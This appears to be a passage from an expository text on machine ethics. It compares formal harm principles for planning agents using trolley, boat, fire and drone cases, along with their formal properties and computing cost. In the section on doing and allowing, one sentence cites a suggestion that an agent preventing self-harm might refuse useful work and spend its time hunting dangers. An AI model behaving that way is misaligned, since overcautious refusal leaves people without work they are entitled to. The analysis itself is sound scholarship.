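Here too, the program has to try different combinations of deletions. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. If the program deletes the light from only one of these actions, the object stays visible, so it must delete the light from both to find that light was the means. But deleting every occurrence can also give the wrong result. If a robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, while deleting only one does.

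The do-no-instrumental-harm principle can forbid a plan that the deletion test permits, even though it looks like a relaxed version of do no harm. Lindner and colleagues give an example with three facts, p, h and g, all false at the start, where h is a harm and g is the goal. The plan's only action, a₀, makes p and h true. An outside event then makes g true if p and h have the same truth value. The same event makes h true whatever happened before.

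| What the program runs | Before the event | Goal g at the end | Harm h at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ with all its effects | p true, h true | true | true |
| a₀ without its effect h | p true, h false | false | true |
| No action | p false, h false | true | true |

For example, a laboratory robot might spill a chemical and record the spill in the log in a single action. An inspector certifies the laboratory if the log matches the floor. Whatever he decides, he then knocks over a bottle of the same chemical himself. If the robot had recorded a spill without causing one, the laboratory would have failed, so the spill was a means to the certificate and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the action. The deletion test permits it, because the chemical would have ended up on the floor even if the robot had done nothing.

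Few real plans will look like this contrived case, but it means a designer can't treat one rule as a looser version of the other. Each permits something the other forbids, since pulling the lever passes the instrumental rule and fails the deletion test.

### Verdicts on the trolley

The table applies the rules to the lever and footbridge cases. In both, refraining is an option and each death counts as a harm.

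| Rule | Permitted in the lever case | Permitted in the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm (deletion test) | Refrain | Refrain |
| No new harm | None | None |
| Remove harm | Pull, refrain | Push, refrain |
| Harm avoidance (Asimovian) | None | None |
| Do no instrumental harm | Pull, refrain | Refrain |

The deletion test forbids pulling because the one person lives if the program removes the pull. It permits refraining because the program then has no action to remove, and the five still die.

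Limarga and colleagues don't discuss the trolley, so the verdicts for no new harm are derived here from the published definition. The derivation relies on the assumptions that both options count as admissible plans and that the final state of each includes the results of the trolley's movement. In the lever case, nobody is dead at the start. Pulling ends with a death that refraining would have avoided, and refraining ends with five deaths that pulling would have avoided, so the rule forbids both. Remove harm permits both because there is no harm at the start to remove.

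The "no new harm" rule can forbid an agent from doing nothing, because its formula has no condition on who or what caused the harm. Limarga and colleagues say the rule captures the idea that an agent should not be directly responsible for harm. But in their own example, it forbids a plan in which a robot extinguishes a fire before evacuating the building, even though the employees are hurt by the fire and not by the robot.

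The verdict also depends on when the plan ends. If the model stopped just after the bystander's choice, nobody would be dead yet, so "no new harm" would permit both options. Lindner and colleagues prevent this in their own planning model by adding empty actions to the end of a short plan until the last outside event has happened.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of harm either. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote the philosopher Bradley, who calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. One problem he considers very serious is preemption, in which one cause produces a harm just before another would have.

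Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. Two camps stand close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all, and the drone can't clearly tell which is which. It drops the bomb for the refugees' sake, but the camp it hits turns out to be theirs. Someone could defend the bombing as follows:

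1. The do-no-harm principle forbids an action only if the action causes harm.
2. An action causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.
3. The refugees would have died without the bombing.
4. So the do-no-harm principle does not forbid the bombing.

The conclusion is hard to accept, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by rejecting step 2, the but-for test. The deletion test relies on step 2, so it permits the bombing. It can handle two sufficient causes when both are actions in the plan, as with the two doses of poison, but it never removes other agents' actions. The Asimovian rule forbids the bombing if the drone could have saved the refugees, for instance by bombing the rebels, but permits it if nothing could have saved them.

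The alternative to the but-for test is a more elaborate definition of causation by Halpern. Beckers and colleagues explain it with Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. H is true if he has a heart attack, C if the cannonball hits him, S if he dies of the heart attack, K if the cannonball kills him and D if he is dead:

S := H

K := C ∧ ¬S

D := S ∨ K

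In the actual case, H, C, S and D are true and K is false. If the program sets H to false and recomputes everything, S becomes false, K becomes true and Batman still dies, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. Halpern's definition allows the program to hold other variables at their actual values during the intervention. With H set to false and K held at false, D becomes false, so the heart attack caused the death under this definition.

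Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the program ignores the path from Alice's action to Eve's and finds that Alice harmed Bob. They object that Halpern's definition, which lets the program hold any variables fixed, finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If the program changes the officer's choice but holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier survives. The officer therefore harmed him by the definition of Beckers and colleagues, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer chose.

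Beckers and colleagues object in turn that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. The complaint is fair, but two cases from Richens and colleagues suggest that some such freedom is necessary. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, a captor is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop the captor, shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and Alice didn't, yet the equations and the ranking of outcomes are the same for the two cases. Any rule that uses only those must give both cases the same verdict, so a designer who wants different verdicts must add information, such as which paths matter or what the agent intended.

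### Doing and allowing

Another problem that Bradley considers very serious is how to distinguish harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. Under the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens and colleagues call the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. In a standard objection, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept them, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, and few people would agree.

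Beckers and colleagues solve this with a default utility d, the level of well-being that the person could expect. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome's utility is below d.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is not having them and he suffers no harm. If he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, his default would be higher and not getting them would harm him. A waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

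Richens and colleagues use a default action in place of a default utility. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken that action, such as keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines by default may prescribe a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction, and the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, even if blamelessly. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who asks whether the drug was harmful is implicitly comparing it with no treatment, so no treatment should be the default for that question.

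One objection to default utilities uses a case in which Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who does not know about the plan, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice's decision to keep the clubs also counts as harm, because giving them to Bob would have prevented the robbery.

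In the trolley case, the verdict depends on the default. Suppose the model has a single variable for the lever, which the bystander either pulls or doesn't. Refraining is then a but-for cause of the five deaths, because Beckers and colleagues allow the absence of an action to be a cause. If the default for all six people is to be alive, refraining harms the five and pulling harms the one, so a rule against all harm permits neither. If the default for the five is death, because the trolley is already heading towards them, refraining harms nobody and the rule permits it. Beckers and colleagues don't discuss the trolley, but these verdicts follow from their definition. They defend a similarly low default for a drowning woman whose rescuer breaks her arm, since all that matters to her is presumably to get out alive.

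A formal definition of harm leaves the designer to decide whether allowing harm is as bad as doing it. The designer does this by setting a default or, in HERA, by giving refraining its own variable, which appears in no equation. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people see exactly where they disagree. That is more useful to a court examining a single accident than to a robot's designer, who has to choose defaults in advance for situations that nobody has described yet.

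There are also practical reasons to treat causing harm and failing to prevent it differently. Weld and Etzioni suggest that users would find an agent that prevents people from harming themselves extremely annoying. If it had incomplete information about the world, such an agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

### Degrees of harm

Neither the deletion test nor the rules of Limarga and colleagues distinguish degrees of harm, so both treat a bruise and a death as equal grounds for forbidding a plan. The deletion test uses only the sign of each fact's value, and the rules of Limarga and colleagues use all-or-nothing labels.

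This causes problems when an action replaces a serious harm with a smaller one. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is on course to hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though much less severely than the collision would have.

Whether the deletion test permits this depends on how the designer represents the injury. Suppose Bob's condition is one variable with the values unhurt, slightly injured and severely injured. The plan ends with Bob slightly injured. Without the steering, "slightly injured" would have been false, because he would have been severely injured. The test therefore counts the steering as causing a harm and forbids it, while permitting the collision. Now suppose the designer models the same accident with two facts, "injured" and "severely injured",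 and a severe injury makes both true. The plan ends with Bob injured, but he would have been injured without the steering too, so the test permits it.

Beckers and colleagues assign utilities of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to the collision. They find that hitting the fence harmed Bob because it caused his utility to fall below a default of 1. Strict harm also requires that the alternative would have left him at least as well off. Compared with doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

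Richens and colleagues measure how much harm an action does. Where outcomes are certain, the harm of action a compared with default action ā is

h = max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

and the benefit is max(0, U(a) − U(ā)), where U is the utility of the person affected. If the default is to do nothing, hitting the fence does no harm to Bob and benefits him by 0.5. If the default is to alert him, and he is right, it harms him by 0.5.

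An agent that maximises utility treats one unit of harm as being as bad as one unit of lost benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest maximising U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm, and a larger λ makes the agent more reluctant to do harm. Their measure is for a single person, and applying it to several people can give different results depending on how harm is measured. If the trolley model pools all six lives into one utility, pulling raises the total from −4 to 4 and appears to harm nobody. If the program measures harm person by person and adds it up, pulling harms the one by 2, because he goes from +1 to −1. Pulling then scores 4 − 2λ and refraining scores −4, so pulling is better only if λ is below 4.

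With a λ of 10, the agent would let the five die but would pull the lever to save twelve. Any fixed λ has such a threshold, so this kind of graded rule doesn't give the one person on the sidetrack the absolute protection that the deletion test does. Beckers and colleagues also doubt that simply adding up harms to different people is always appropriate.

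## When the two principles agree and when they conflict

The utilitarian and do-no-harm principles give opposite verdicts in the trolley case, but in many other situations a single option satisfies both. We can identify these situations by applying both principles to the same list of options and comparing the sets of options they permit. If the sets are identical, the principles agree completely. If the sets only overlap, an agent can still satisfy both by choosing an option from the overlap. If the sets have no option in common, the principles conflict and the agent has to violate at least one.

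### Three cases compared

The table covers the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley case, and the boat case, in which four people will drown unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea. The unmarked verdicts on the lever and footbridge come from the planning paper by Lindner and colleagues, and the one on the boat comes from their HERA paper. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from the published definitions but doesn't appear in the papers that contain them.

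| Principle | Lever | Footbridge | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Pull | Push | Throw |
| Do no harm | Refrain | Refrain | Throw, refrain* |
| No new harm | None* | None* | Throw* |
| Harm avoidance | None | None | Throw* |

The HERA paper's table of verdicts includes the boat but has no row for do no harm, although the software implements that principle. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, supplies the missing definition: an action is permissible if and only if it is not a but-for cause of any bad consequence. When a plan has only one action, this gives the same verdict as the deletion test, because deleting that action has the same effect as setting its variable to false.

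Lindner and Möllney apply the definition to a trolley case with one person on each track. Do no harm forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining, and they note that more people on the track would not change this. The utilitarian principle permits both options because one person dies either way. Refraining therefore satisfies both principles. If a second person is on the main track, the utilitarian principle permits only pulling the lever, so the two principles conflict.

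HERA can also generate reasons for its verdicts. Its reason against pulling is that the death of the person on the sidetrack is bad and that pulling causes it. The number of people on the main track doesn't appear in this reason, so the verdict would be the same if pulling saved five hundred.

### Why both principles permit throwing the man overboard

HERA's model of the boat case has an action a1 for throwing the biggest man into the sea and an action a2 for refraining. The consequences are that the boat sinks (c1), that the biggest man dies (c2) and that the other three die (c3):

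c1 := ¬a1

c2 := a1 ∨ c1

c3 := c1

The sign ∨ means "or". The boat sinks if and only if the crew don't throw the man overboard. He dies if they throw him or if the boat sinks, and the other three die if it sinks. His death counts −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the other three count −3 and their survival +3.

If the crew throw him, he dies and the other three live, for a total of −1 + 3 = 2. If they refrain, all four die, for a total of −1 − 3 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits only throwing him.

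To apply do no harm to throwing, whose only bad consequence is the man's death, the program sets a1 to false and recomputes the rest. The boat then sinks, which makes c1 true and keeps c2 true. The man would have died anyway, so throwing him is not a but-for cause of his death, and do no harm permits it. Do no harm also permits refraining, because a2 appears in none of the equations. Throwing is the only option that satisfies both principles.

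Lindner and colleagues use the same but-for argument in the HERA paper to explain why the principle of double effect permits throwing the man. The agreement comes from the second equation. If a designer wrote c2 := a1 instead, the man would survive the sinking in the model, and the case would have the same form as the lever case.

Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, sort dilemmas by whether those who die if someone acts would also die if no one did. In the lever case, the person who dies if the bystander acts would live if the bystander refrained. The same is true of a pregnant woman whose triplets doctors can save only by a treatment that kills her. In the boat case, the man who dies if the crew act is one of the four who die if they refrain. Similarly, if terrorists are about to crash a hijacked airplane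 into a populated area and the military can shoot it down where nobody is on the ground, the passengers die either way.

When the choice is between one action and doing nothing, the do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing, and it permits the action if and only if every harm that follows would have happened anyway. The utilitarian principle forbids doing nothing if and only if the action has higher total utility. The two principles therefore conflict exactly when the action adds a harm and still has higher total utility.

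The test also shows when the number of people affects the utilitarian verdict. In the lever case, the verdict would change if the five people were on the sidetrack and the one person on the main track. In the airplane case, the passengers die whether or not the plane is shot down, so their deaths cancel out in the comparison. Shooting it down has the higher total utility even with three hundred passengers on board and one person on the ground.

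The agreement in the boat case depends on the but-for test, under which the drone was also permitted to bomb refugees who were about to die anyway. Halpern's definition of causation handles such cases by letting the program hold other variables at their actual values. If the crew throw the man, the boat stays afloat, so the program can hold c1 at false while it changes a1 to false. Then c2 becomes false, so throwing him caused his death. Under this definition, do no harm permits only refraining and conflicts with the utilitarian principle. The HERA paper mentions Halpern's more elaborate definitions in a footnote but sets them aside as irrelevant to its purposes.

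Describing the harm more finely would have the same effect. The man dies minutes sooner if the crew throw him overboard than if he goes down with the boat. If a designer records the loss of those minutes as a separate harm, throwing him overboard is a but-for cause of that harm, so the do-no-harm principle forbids it. The utilitarian principle still permits throwing him overboard, unless the designer values those minutes above three lives.

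### The burning building

The fire example by Limarga and colleagues has more options. The robot can evacuate the employees (evac), extinguish the fire (extg) and call the fire department (call). These are the permitted plans when both injuries and fire damage count:

| Rule | Permitted plans |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian, one combined value | [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call], [extg, evac], [extg, evac, call] |
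| Utilitarian, safety ranked first | [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call] |
| No new harm | [evac], [evac, call], [evac, call, extg], [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call] |
| Remove harm | [extg], [extg, call], [extg, evac], [extg, call, evac], [extg, evac, call] |
| Harm avoidance | None |

The utilitarian rule with one combined value permits four plans, and the no-new-harm rule permits five. They share [evac, extg] and [evac, extg, call], so a robot can satisfy both rules by evacuating the building and then putting out the fire straight away.

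The other three plans that satisfy the no new harm principle fail the utilitarian rule. Two of them, [evac] and [evac, call], never extinguish the fire. The no new harm principle permits them because the fire was already burning at the start. The third, [evac, call, extg], extinguishes the fire only after the robot makes a phone call. The fire therefore burns longer, which would explain why the plan falls short of the highest value.

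The other two utilitarian plans, [extg, evac] and [extg, evac, call], satisfy the remove harm rule but violate the no new harm rule, because employees get hurt while the robot is fighting the fire. Each of the four utilitarian plans therefore satisfies only one of these two rules, so none satisfies harm avoidance, which requires both.

The overlap between the utilitarian rule and no new harm depends on a tie in value between [evac, extg] and [extg, evac]. The designer's numbers make the injuries in one plan exactly as bad as the extra damage in the other. If injuries counted slightly more, the utilitarian rule would permit only the two plans that begin with evacuation, both of which also satisfy no new harm. If damage counted slightly more, it would permit only the two that begin with extinguishing the fire, and the rules would conflict even though the situation and the no-new-harm rule had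 not changed.

Ranking safety before damage avoids this sensitivity. It permits only [evac, extg] and [evac, extg, call], the two plans that both the utilitarian rule with a combined value and the no-new-harm rule permit. The results match because nobody gets hurt in any of the five plans that begin with evacuation, so their combined values can differ only because of the fire. Among these five, the plans with the highest combined value are therefore those with the best outcome for the building, which the ranking also selects.

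### A condition for exact agreement

If the robot's designer counts only injuries, the results are simpler. The utilitarian rule and harm avoidance then permit the same five plans, all of which begin with evacuation. This is an instance of a general result, which Limarga and colleagues don't state but which follows from their definitions:

*Suppose that a plan's value is a negative weighted sum of finitely many harms, and that harm avoidance permits at least one plan. Then the utilitarian rule and harm avoidance permit exactly the same plans.*

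A negative weighted sum means that each harm has a positive weight and that

value(π) = −(the sum of the weights of all harms that hold at the end of π)

A plan that ends without any harm has a value of 0, and every harm lowers the value by its weight. The proof has five steps:

1. Let U be the set of unavoidable harms, meaning those that hold at the end of every available plan.
2. Every plan ends with all the harms in U. No plan can therefore have a value above v*, which is minus the sum of the weights of the harms in U.
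3. A plan reaches v* if and only if it ends with no harm outside U, because any further harm has a positive weight and lowers the value.
4. Harm avoidance tolerates a harm at the end of a plan only if every available plan ends with it. It therefore permits exactly the plans that end with no harm outside U, which by step 3 are the plans with the value v*.
5. If there is at least one such plan, v* is the highest available value. The utilitarian rule then permits exactly the plans with that value, which are the plans that harm avoidance permits.

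In the boat case, the biggest man's death is the only unavoidable harm, so v* is −1 if only deaths count. Throwing him gives −1 and refraining gives −4, so harm avoidance and the utilitarian rule both permit only throwing him. HERA's credits for survival don't change these verdicts.

Both rules have to use the same list of options. In the case of the parcel delivery that wakes a baby, if only one rule's list includes staying put, the rules can give different verdicts solely because their lists differ, which can be mistaken for a disagreement about ethics.

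The exact weights don't matter as long as the two conditions hold. A designer who can't decide whether a broken leg is as bad as ten broken vases or a thousand can choose any positive weights and get the same permitted plans. The value doesn't have to be a sum either. Steps 2 and 3 use the sum only to ensure that adding a harm makes an outcome worse, so the result also holds if two injuries together are worse than their separate harms added up, or if the designer ranks harms by kind.

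### Where conflict comes from

A conflict between the utilitarian rule and harm avoidance therefore requires a trade-off between harms or a good other than the absence of harm.

In a trade-off, every available plan ends with a harm that some other plan would have avoided. Harm avoidance then permits no plan, while the utilitarian rule still permits the least bad one, provided the number of plans is finite. The lever and footbridge cases are trade-offs, and so is the fire case when both harms are counted. Adding an option can remove the trade-off. If the bystander in the lever case also has a brake, both rules permit only braking.

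A new option can also create a trade-off. Suppose that two of the people on the boat, Ann and Ben, are each heavy enough that throwing either one overboard would save the rest. Ann's death is now avoidable because the crew could throw Ben instead, and Ben's is avoidable because they could throw Ann. Harm avoidance therefore forbids throwing either of them, and it also forbids refraining. The utilitarian rule permits throwing either, if their lives count equally. The deletion test also permits throwing either, because each would have drowned if the crew had done nothing. Harm avoidance is hard to defend here, since it permits sacrificing someone when there is only one possible victim but permits nothing when the crew could choose between two.

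The two principles can conflict even when a harmless option is available, because the utilitarian rule also counts goods other than the absence of harm. In the example of the company that frames its manager, false testimony gains 10,000 shareholders one point each and sends one person to prison. Harm avoidance permits telling the truth, because nobody gets hurt. If the prison sentence counts as −2, the utilitarian rule permits only the false testimony.

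Such goods don't always lead to conflict. If a robot can either stand idle or play music that the residents enjoy, and neither action does any harm, harm avoidance permits both and the utilitarian rule permits only playing the music. The robot can satisfy both rules by playing it.

Which of the two sources a conflict comes from depends partly on which facts the designer labels as harms. If the designer counts each shareholder's missed gain as a harm, telling the truth also leads to avoidable harms, so harm avoidance permits neither option. The conflict between a harm and a good then becomes a trade-off between harms. The utilitarian verdict doesn't change as long as the utilities stay the same.

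### Why the result does not extend to the deletion test

The deletion test always permits doing nothing, so it can't match a rule that sometimes requires action. Suppose a child is drowning and a lifeguard robot can pull her out without hurting anyone. Her death is the only harm in the model. Harm avoidance and the utilitarian rule both permit only the rescue, as the general result implies. The deletion test permits the rescue but also lets the robot stand and watch, because the robot doesn't cause the drowning.

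Part of the result still holds. Lindner and colleagues proved that every plan permitted by harm avoidance also passes the deletion test, if the shortened versions of the plan count as alternatives. If only harms have value and harm avoidance permits at least one plan, the utilitarian principle permits the same plans as harm avoidance, so every plan it permits also passes the deletion test. Under these conditions, the utilitarian principle never conflicts with do no harm and is the stricter of the two.

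When harm avoidance permits nothing, the utilitarian rule and the deletion test conflict in some cases but not in others. They conflict in the ordinary lever case. If the five people are on the sidetrack and the one person is on the main track, both permit refraining. Harm avoidance also permits nothing in the choice between Ann and Ben, but the other two share a permitted option there.

A designer who uses the deletion test therefore has fewer conflicts with utilitarianism to resolve than one who uses harm avoidance. However, a robot that satisfies the test may ignore a drowning child, so the designer needs another rule, or a suitable goal, to make it help.

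### How people judge these cases

Neither principle matches common judgements of both trolley cases. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) cites research in which people tended to accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man off the bridge. The utilitarian principle permits both actions, and the do-no-harm principle forbids both.

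Berreby and colleagues explain the pattern by the principle of double effect, because only the death of the man on the bridge is a means of saving the five. They treat pushing as neutral in itself, unlike stealing or lying, so the verdict against it depends on how the man's death is used and the intention behind it. In the planning model by Lindner and colleagues, the push itself is assigned −1, which is another reason it is forbidden under double effect.

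In the psychological study that Lindner and colleagues cite in the HERA paper, Kuhnert and colleagues examined how hard people find such decisions. They compared the lever and pregnancy cases, where the Pareto principle permits refraining but the utilitarian principle doesn't, with the boat case, where the two principles agree. They predicted that people would find the lever and pregnancy cases equally difficult and the boat case easier.

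Sixty participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each saw three pairs of dilemmas. For each pair, they judged which decision was more difficult, given that the aim was to save lives, and then rated how much more difficult it was on a slider from 0 to 100.

| Pair | Participants who found each more difficult |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and lever | Pregnancy 30, lever 30 |
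| Pregnancy and boat | Pregnancy 38, boat 22 |
| Lever and boat | Lever 44, boat 16 |

The choices fit the prediction, but the evidence is stronger for one comparison with the boat than for the other. If participants had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 16 would occur less than once in 2,000 samples. A split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would occur in about 5.2% of samples, just above the conventional 5% threshold, although Kuhnert and colleagues report that the result meets it. The slider ratings showed no significant differences. For example, people who found the lever case harder than the boat case gave an average rating of 50, and those who found the boat case harder gave 44.

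The experiment also can't show which conflict between principles people were responding to. Do no harm and the Pareto principle each share a permissible option with the utilitarian principle in the boat case but not in the other two, so the results fit equally well with the idea that people find a decision hard when the best outcome requires causing harm. Some other feature of the boat story might also have made it seem easier, since participants saw no other dilemma with its structure. Kuhnert and colleagues described the airplane case in their theory but didn't test it, and they called for a replication with more participants and better-balanced materials.

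A later conference abstract, *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), reports the same pattern, again with 60 participants and the same three dilemmas. It may describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

*Dual processes and moral conflict* provides more independent support. It reports three studies of classic dilemmas, in which utilitarian and deontological considerations (those based on duties rather than outcomes) conflicted in some dilemmas and agreed in others. People were less confident and had more difficulty when the considerations conflicted. This effect was just as strong when they performed a demanding second task at the same time, which suggests that people can sense a conflict between principles without deliberating.

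## Testing an encoded principle: formal properties, computing cost and verification

An exact formula can still misrepresent the principle it encodes. Limarga and colleagues complain that most researchers in machine ethics base their formulas solely on their own intuitions, without justifying their choice of principle or formally comparing it with others. They propose writing down the general properties each principle should have, then proving whether the formula has them.

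They define 15 properties, eight from the ethics literature and seven from social choice theory, which studies how to get from preferences to choices. Researchers in that field use such properties to compare voting rules.

### The fifteen properties

In the formulas below, EP(Π) is the set of plans that a principle permits from the list Π, and the starting situation stays fixed.

Consequential equivalence means that two plans with the same end state get the same verdict:

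if π ∈ EP(Π) and state(π) = state(π′), then π′ ∈ EP(Π), for all π′ ∈ Π

Limarga and colleagues call this the hallmark of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong.

Maximal welfare means that no available plan is better than a permitted one:

if π ∈ EP(Π) and π′ ∈ Π, then goodness(π′) ≤ goodness(π)

Independence means that a permitted plan stays permissible on any other list Π′ that contains it:

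EP(Π) ∩ Π′ ⊆ EP(Π′)

Harmlessness means that a principle that permits a plan also permits every plan that ends with the same harms or only some of them:

if π ∈ EP(Π) and harms(π′) ⊆ harms(π), then π′ ∈ EP(Π), for all π′ ∈ Π

The other four ethical properties are:

- Aggregationism: a principle that permits a plan also permits every plan that is at least as good.
- Beneficence: every permitted plan leaves things better than they were at the start.
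- Positive responsibility: the verdict depends only on the facts that a plan makes newly true.
- Negative responsibility: the verdict depends only on the facts that were true at the start and are still true at the end.

The properties from social choice theory mostly concern changes to the list:

- Consistency preservation: the principle permits at least one plan from any list that isn't empty.
- Iteration: applying the principle again to the plans it has permitted removes none of them.
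- Chernoff: a permitted plan stays permissible on any shorter list that contains it.
- Cut: a permitted plan stays permissible when only impermissible plans leave the list.
- Aizerman: no plan becomes permissible when only impermissible plans leave the list.
- Sen: if some plan is permissible on each of two lists, then every plan that is permissible on their overlap is permissible on both.
- Arrow: if a shorter list keeps at least one permitted plan, the principle permits exactly the permitted plans that the list kept.

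Chernoff has the same formula as independence but applies only when Π′ is contained in Π. The utilitarian principle satisfies Chernoff because the best plan on a list is still the best after other plans are removed. It does not satisfy independence, since a different list may contain a better plan.

### Which principle has which property

The first five verdict columns give Limarga and colleagues' results. "Better than the start" is the rule they call hedonism. The last column follows from Lindner and colleagues' definition of the deletion test, which Limarga and colleagues don't examine.

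| Property | Utilitarian | Better than the start | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal welfare | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Aggregationism | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Independence | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Beneficence | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
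| Positive responsibility | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Negative responsibility | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harmlessness | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency preservation | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if doing nothing is on the list |
| Aizerman | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iteration, cut, Chernoff, Sen, Arrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harm avoidance has neither responsibility property because it covers both new harms and old ones, so its verdict depends on the new and old facts together. Limarga and colleagues find this somewhat counter-intuitive, since harm avoidance combines a rule that has one of the properties with a rule that has the other.

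The "yes" for the no-new-harm principle under positive responsibility holds only if each harm is a single fact. Suppose gas is leaking in a kitchen, and the only harm is the combination of gas and a flame. One plan lights the stove, and another shuts off the gas before lighting it. Both plans make the same fact newly true, that there is a flame, but the principle permits only the second.

All three harm rules fail Aizerman, which matters for programs that filter plans in stages. If an earlier filter leaves only one plan, every harm at the end of that plan counts as unavoidable, so harm avoidance permits the plan however harmful it is. In the fire example, when injuries and damage are both counted, harm avoidance permits nothing from the full list but would permit evacuation if it were the only plan listed. A designer who combines a harm rule with other filters should therefore apply the harm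 rule to the full list. The order matters less for the utilitarian principle, because removing inferior plans never changes which plans are best.

A principle with more of these properties isn't necessarily better. A function that never permits anything has all 15 except consistency preservation, because those 14 only set conditions on the plans a principle permits. The utilitarian principle has ten.

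Limarga and colleagues identify consequential equivalence, maximal welfare and aggregationism as the distinguishing properties of utilitarianism, and the function that permits nothing has all three. They acknowledge that they have no representation result, which would show that a set of properties fits one principle and no other. For utilitarianism, one follows from their definitions if the lists are finite and consistency preservation joins the set:

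1. By consistency preservation, the function permits at least one plan from any list that isn't empty.
2. By maximal welfare, it permits only plans that no available plan beats.
3. By aggregationism, it permits every plan that is at least as good as a permitted one, so it permits all the best plans.

The function therefore returns exactly the best plans, as the utilitarian rule does. An engineer who proves that a program has these three properties has shown that it is utilitarian, although its goodness function may still measure the wrong thing.

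### The same end state, a different verdict

The first row of the table shows that only the deletion test violates consequential equivalence, which requires plans with the same end state to get the same verdict. The earlier example of the wet kitchen floor proves the violation. Whether the robot does nothing or mops the floor dry and then spills water on it, the floor ends up wet, and nothing else in the model differs. Yet the deletion test permits doing nothing and forbids the other plan, because the floor would be dry without the spill.

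The example also explains four other "no" entries in that column. Plans with the same end state have the same goodness, harms, new facts and old facts, so any principle with aggregationism, harmlessness or either responsibility property would have to treat them alike.

Lindner and colleagues describe do-no-harm principles as consequentialist, but their own version doesn't meet Limarga and colleagues' criterion for consequentialism. Although it judges plans by outcomes and ignores motives, its verdict depends on which outcomes the agent's actions caused, and that information isn't in the end state.

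A defender could add the fact "the robot has spilled water" to the state. The two plans would then end in different states, so the example would no longer violate the property. However, the same change would make almost any rule consequentialist. Even an absolute ban on lying would pass if the state recorded every lie. The do-no-harm principle is more accurately described as a rule about causing harm. The utilitarian principle depends only on the end state, whereas do no harm also depends on the history that led to it.

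To save time, many planning programs treat two routes to the same state as interchangeable and keep only one. That is safe under the utilitarian rule, but under the deletion test the discarded route may be the only permissible one.

### How much computing a verdict takes

Lindner and colleagues also prove how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work can grow as the input gets longer:

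- A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.
- A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding that proof takes very long.
- A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an exponential amount of time.

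A problem is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Principle | What the program may have to search | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsically bad actions | The actions in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | All subsets of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
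| Do no instrumental harm, double effect | All subsets of the places where a harmful effect occurs | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | All states the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |

The program checks a plan for intrinsically bad actions by reading the value of each action once, so checking a plan twice as long takes about twice as much work.

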